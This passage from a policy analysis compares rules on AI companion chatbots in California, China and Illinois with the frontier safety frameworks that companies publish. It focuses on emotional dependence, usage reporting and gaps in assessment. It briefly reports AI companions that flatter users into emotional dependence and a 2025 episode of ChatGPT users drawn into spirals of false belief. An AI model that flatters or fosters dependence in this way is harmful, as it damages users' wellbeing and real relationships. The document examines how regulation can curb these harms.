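The provision that most directly addresses sustained use protects children. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break every three hours during a long interaction, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The required annual report does not cover dependence or length of use. People injured by a violation can sue, according to the summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Courts may therefore examine individual cases that are not visible in the annual figures.

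### China's rules on dependence

China's Interim Measures on human-like interactive services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, are the only rules compared here that name dependence as something companies must prevent. Providers may not flatter users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships (City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). They also may not make replacing social contact or encouraging addiction a goal of their service.

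A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial internet regulator when:

- it launches the service or adds a related feature
- new technology changes the service significantly
- the service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- the service may endanger national security or the public interest

The regulator can also order an assessment at other times. Mayer Brown (2026) lists the same user numbers in its summary of the December 2025 draft, so the thresholds did not change in the final text.

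A size threshold is a poor substitute for a trigger based on length of use, though it makes sense because a fault in a popular service harms more people. A companion could have the same 90,000 monthly users for three years, all increasingly attached to it, without reaching the threshold for active users. The Measures also do not specify how often a service must repeat the assessment once it has passed a threshold. Provincial regulators review the reports every year, but this review only checks documents and does not by itself require a new test.

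The assessment must cover how the provider identifies and helps users in extreme distress, how it handles complaints, and the number, ages and usage time of its users. Of everything these rules require, usage time is the closest to a measure of sustained use, but the Measures do not define it. A company might therefore report average minutes per day without showing whether people had been using the service for a week or a year.

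Under the Measures, a provider that finds a user becoming excessively dependent must prominently remind them that they are talking to an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind users to watch their time. A student who confides in an AI companion for half an hour every night might never see the two-hour reminder. The duty to respond to dependence could help this student, but the Measures do not define excessive dependence or specify how to detect it.

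The Measures exclude work assistants, educational services and question-answering tools that do not involve continuing emotional interaction. It is less clear whether they cover a general assistant that some people use for homework and others as a confidant. OpenAI has observed growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and other general assistants may attract similar use.

China's fines for AI companion services are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). But regulators can order a company to stop offering a service, and app stores must check that a companion has completed its assessment before listing it. Removal from app stores would probably cost a popular app far more than the fine.

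辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, attributes the difference between the two countries to their assumptions about users. American companion laws let people decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervene in extreme cases such as suicide. China's draft treated users as vulnerable within the relationship. This fits both sets of rules well, since California counts crisis referrals while China requires companies to look for dependence.

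Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the rules identify vulnerable groups too simply and should take a person's mental condition into account. The final Measures give special protection to minors and the elderly, but the psychiatric cases linked to chatbots suggest that some adults outside these groups are also vulnerable.

### What companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it will identify and control catastrophic risks from its models. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but the new laws increasingly rely on them. What a company writes in its framework therefore affects what a regulator or auditor can later hold it to.

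*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without inventing new practices.

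Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the finding most relevant to long-term use. Their frameworks focus on risks chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and include no process for noticing new kinds of harm. Monitoring only for listed harms would be a poor way to discover a problem like the spirals of false belief that some ChatGPT users experienced in 2025.

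Companies with low scores may still look for problems, because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promise in their documents and acknowledge that practice may differ. OpenAI's replay method, for example, includes an automated search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued. But a company can drop a practice it never promised to continue, and outsiders may not find out.

The commitments companies do make are often loose. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and some measure a company's risk relative to its competitors, so standards could fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker in later versions without a clear justification. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover frameworks published by 2025, which companies may have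 revised since.

Dependence and other interaction harms are largely outside this system because the frameworks concern catastrophic risks. OpenAI tests its models for replies that encourage emotional reliance and reports the results in system cards, but an Illinois auditor checking how the company manages catastrophic risk would have no obvious reason to examine those tests.

### How strict should the rules be?

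Cost is one reason for caution. Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork of state laws, and the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers. The companies covered by the frontier laws can afford an annual audit. Cost is a stronger objection to companion chatbot rules, because SB 243 applies to small operators too, and having to survey users for months could be a serious expense for a start-up.

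Monitoring users after release is hard to reconcile with privacy. China requires providers to collect users' ages and, where needed, an emergency contact, and to notify a guardian or that contact when a user's life appears to be in danger. To do this, a company must monitor intimate conversations and know whom to call. California's reports contain no personal information, which protects users but prevents the state from telling whether a few people account for most of the referrals.

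The science of managing these risks is also immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, and that researchers lack a stable consensus on how to manage the new risks. If lawmakers set a maximum acceptable increase in loneliness, they would have no research to support the number they chose.

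Supporters of stricter rules reply that the public currently has to trust the companies. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, quoted by the Illinois Senate Democrats, argues that SB 315 "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". The findings of Stelling and colleagues support his argument, because outsiders cannot verify a promise that leaves every important decision to the company.

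Measures of dependence are immature, which is a good reason not to set legal limits on it yet but a weaker reason not to require any data. Researchers know so little about long-term use partly because only companies have the records. A law could require large providers to publish the share of conversations their classifiers flag for emotional reliance or self-harm, separately for new and long-term users, and to disclose when they change the classifiers. Companies could separate these groups using the broad labels for length of use described earlier, without linking anyone's conversations. Regulators could not tell from the figures whether long use caused the problems, but they could use them to decide what to investigate.

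A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would bring the two kinds of regulation closer together by requiring both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. Because the bill focuses on public safety and children, it might still not cover a college student's growing dependence on an AI companion.
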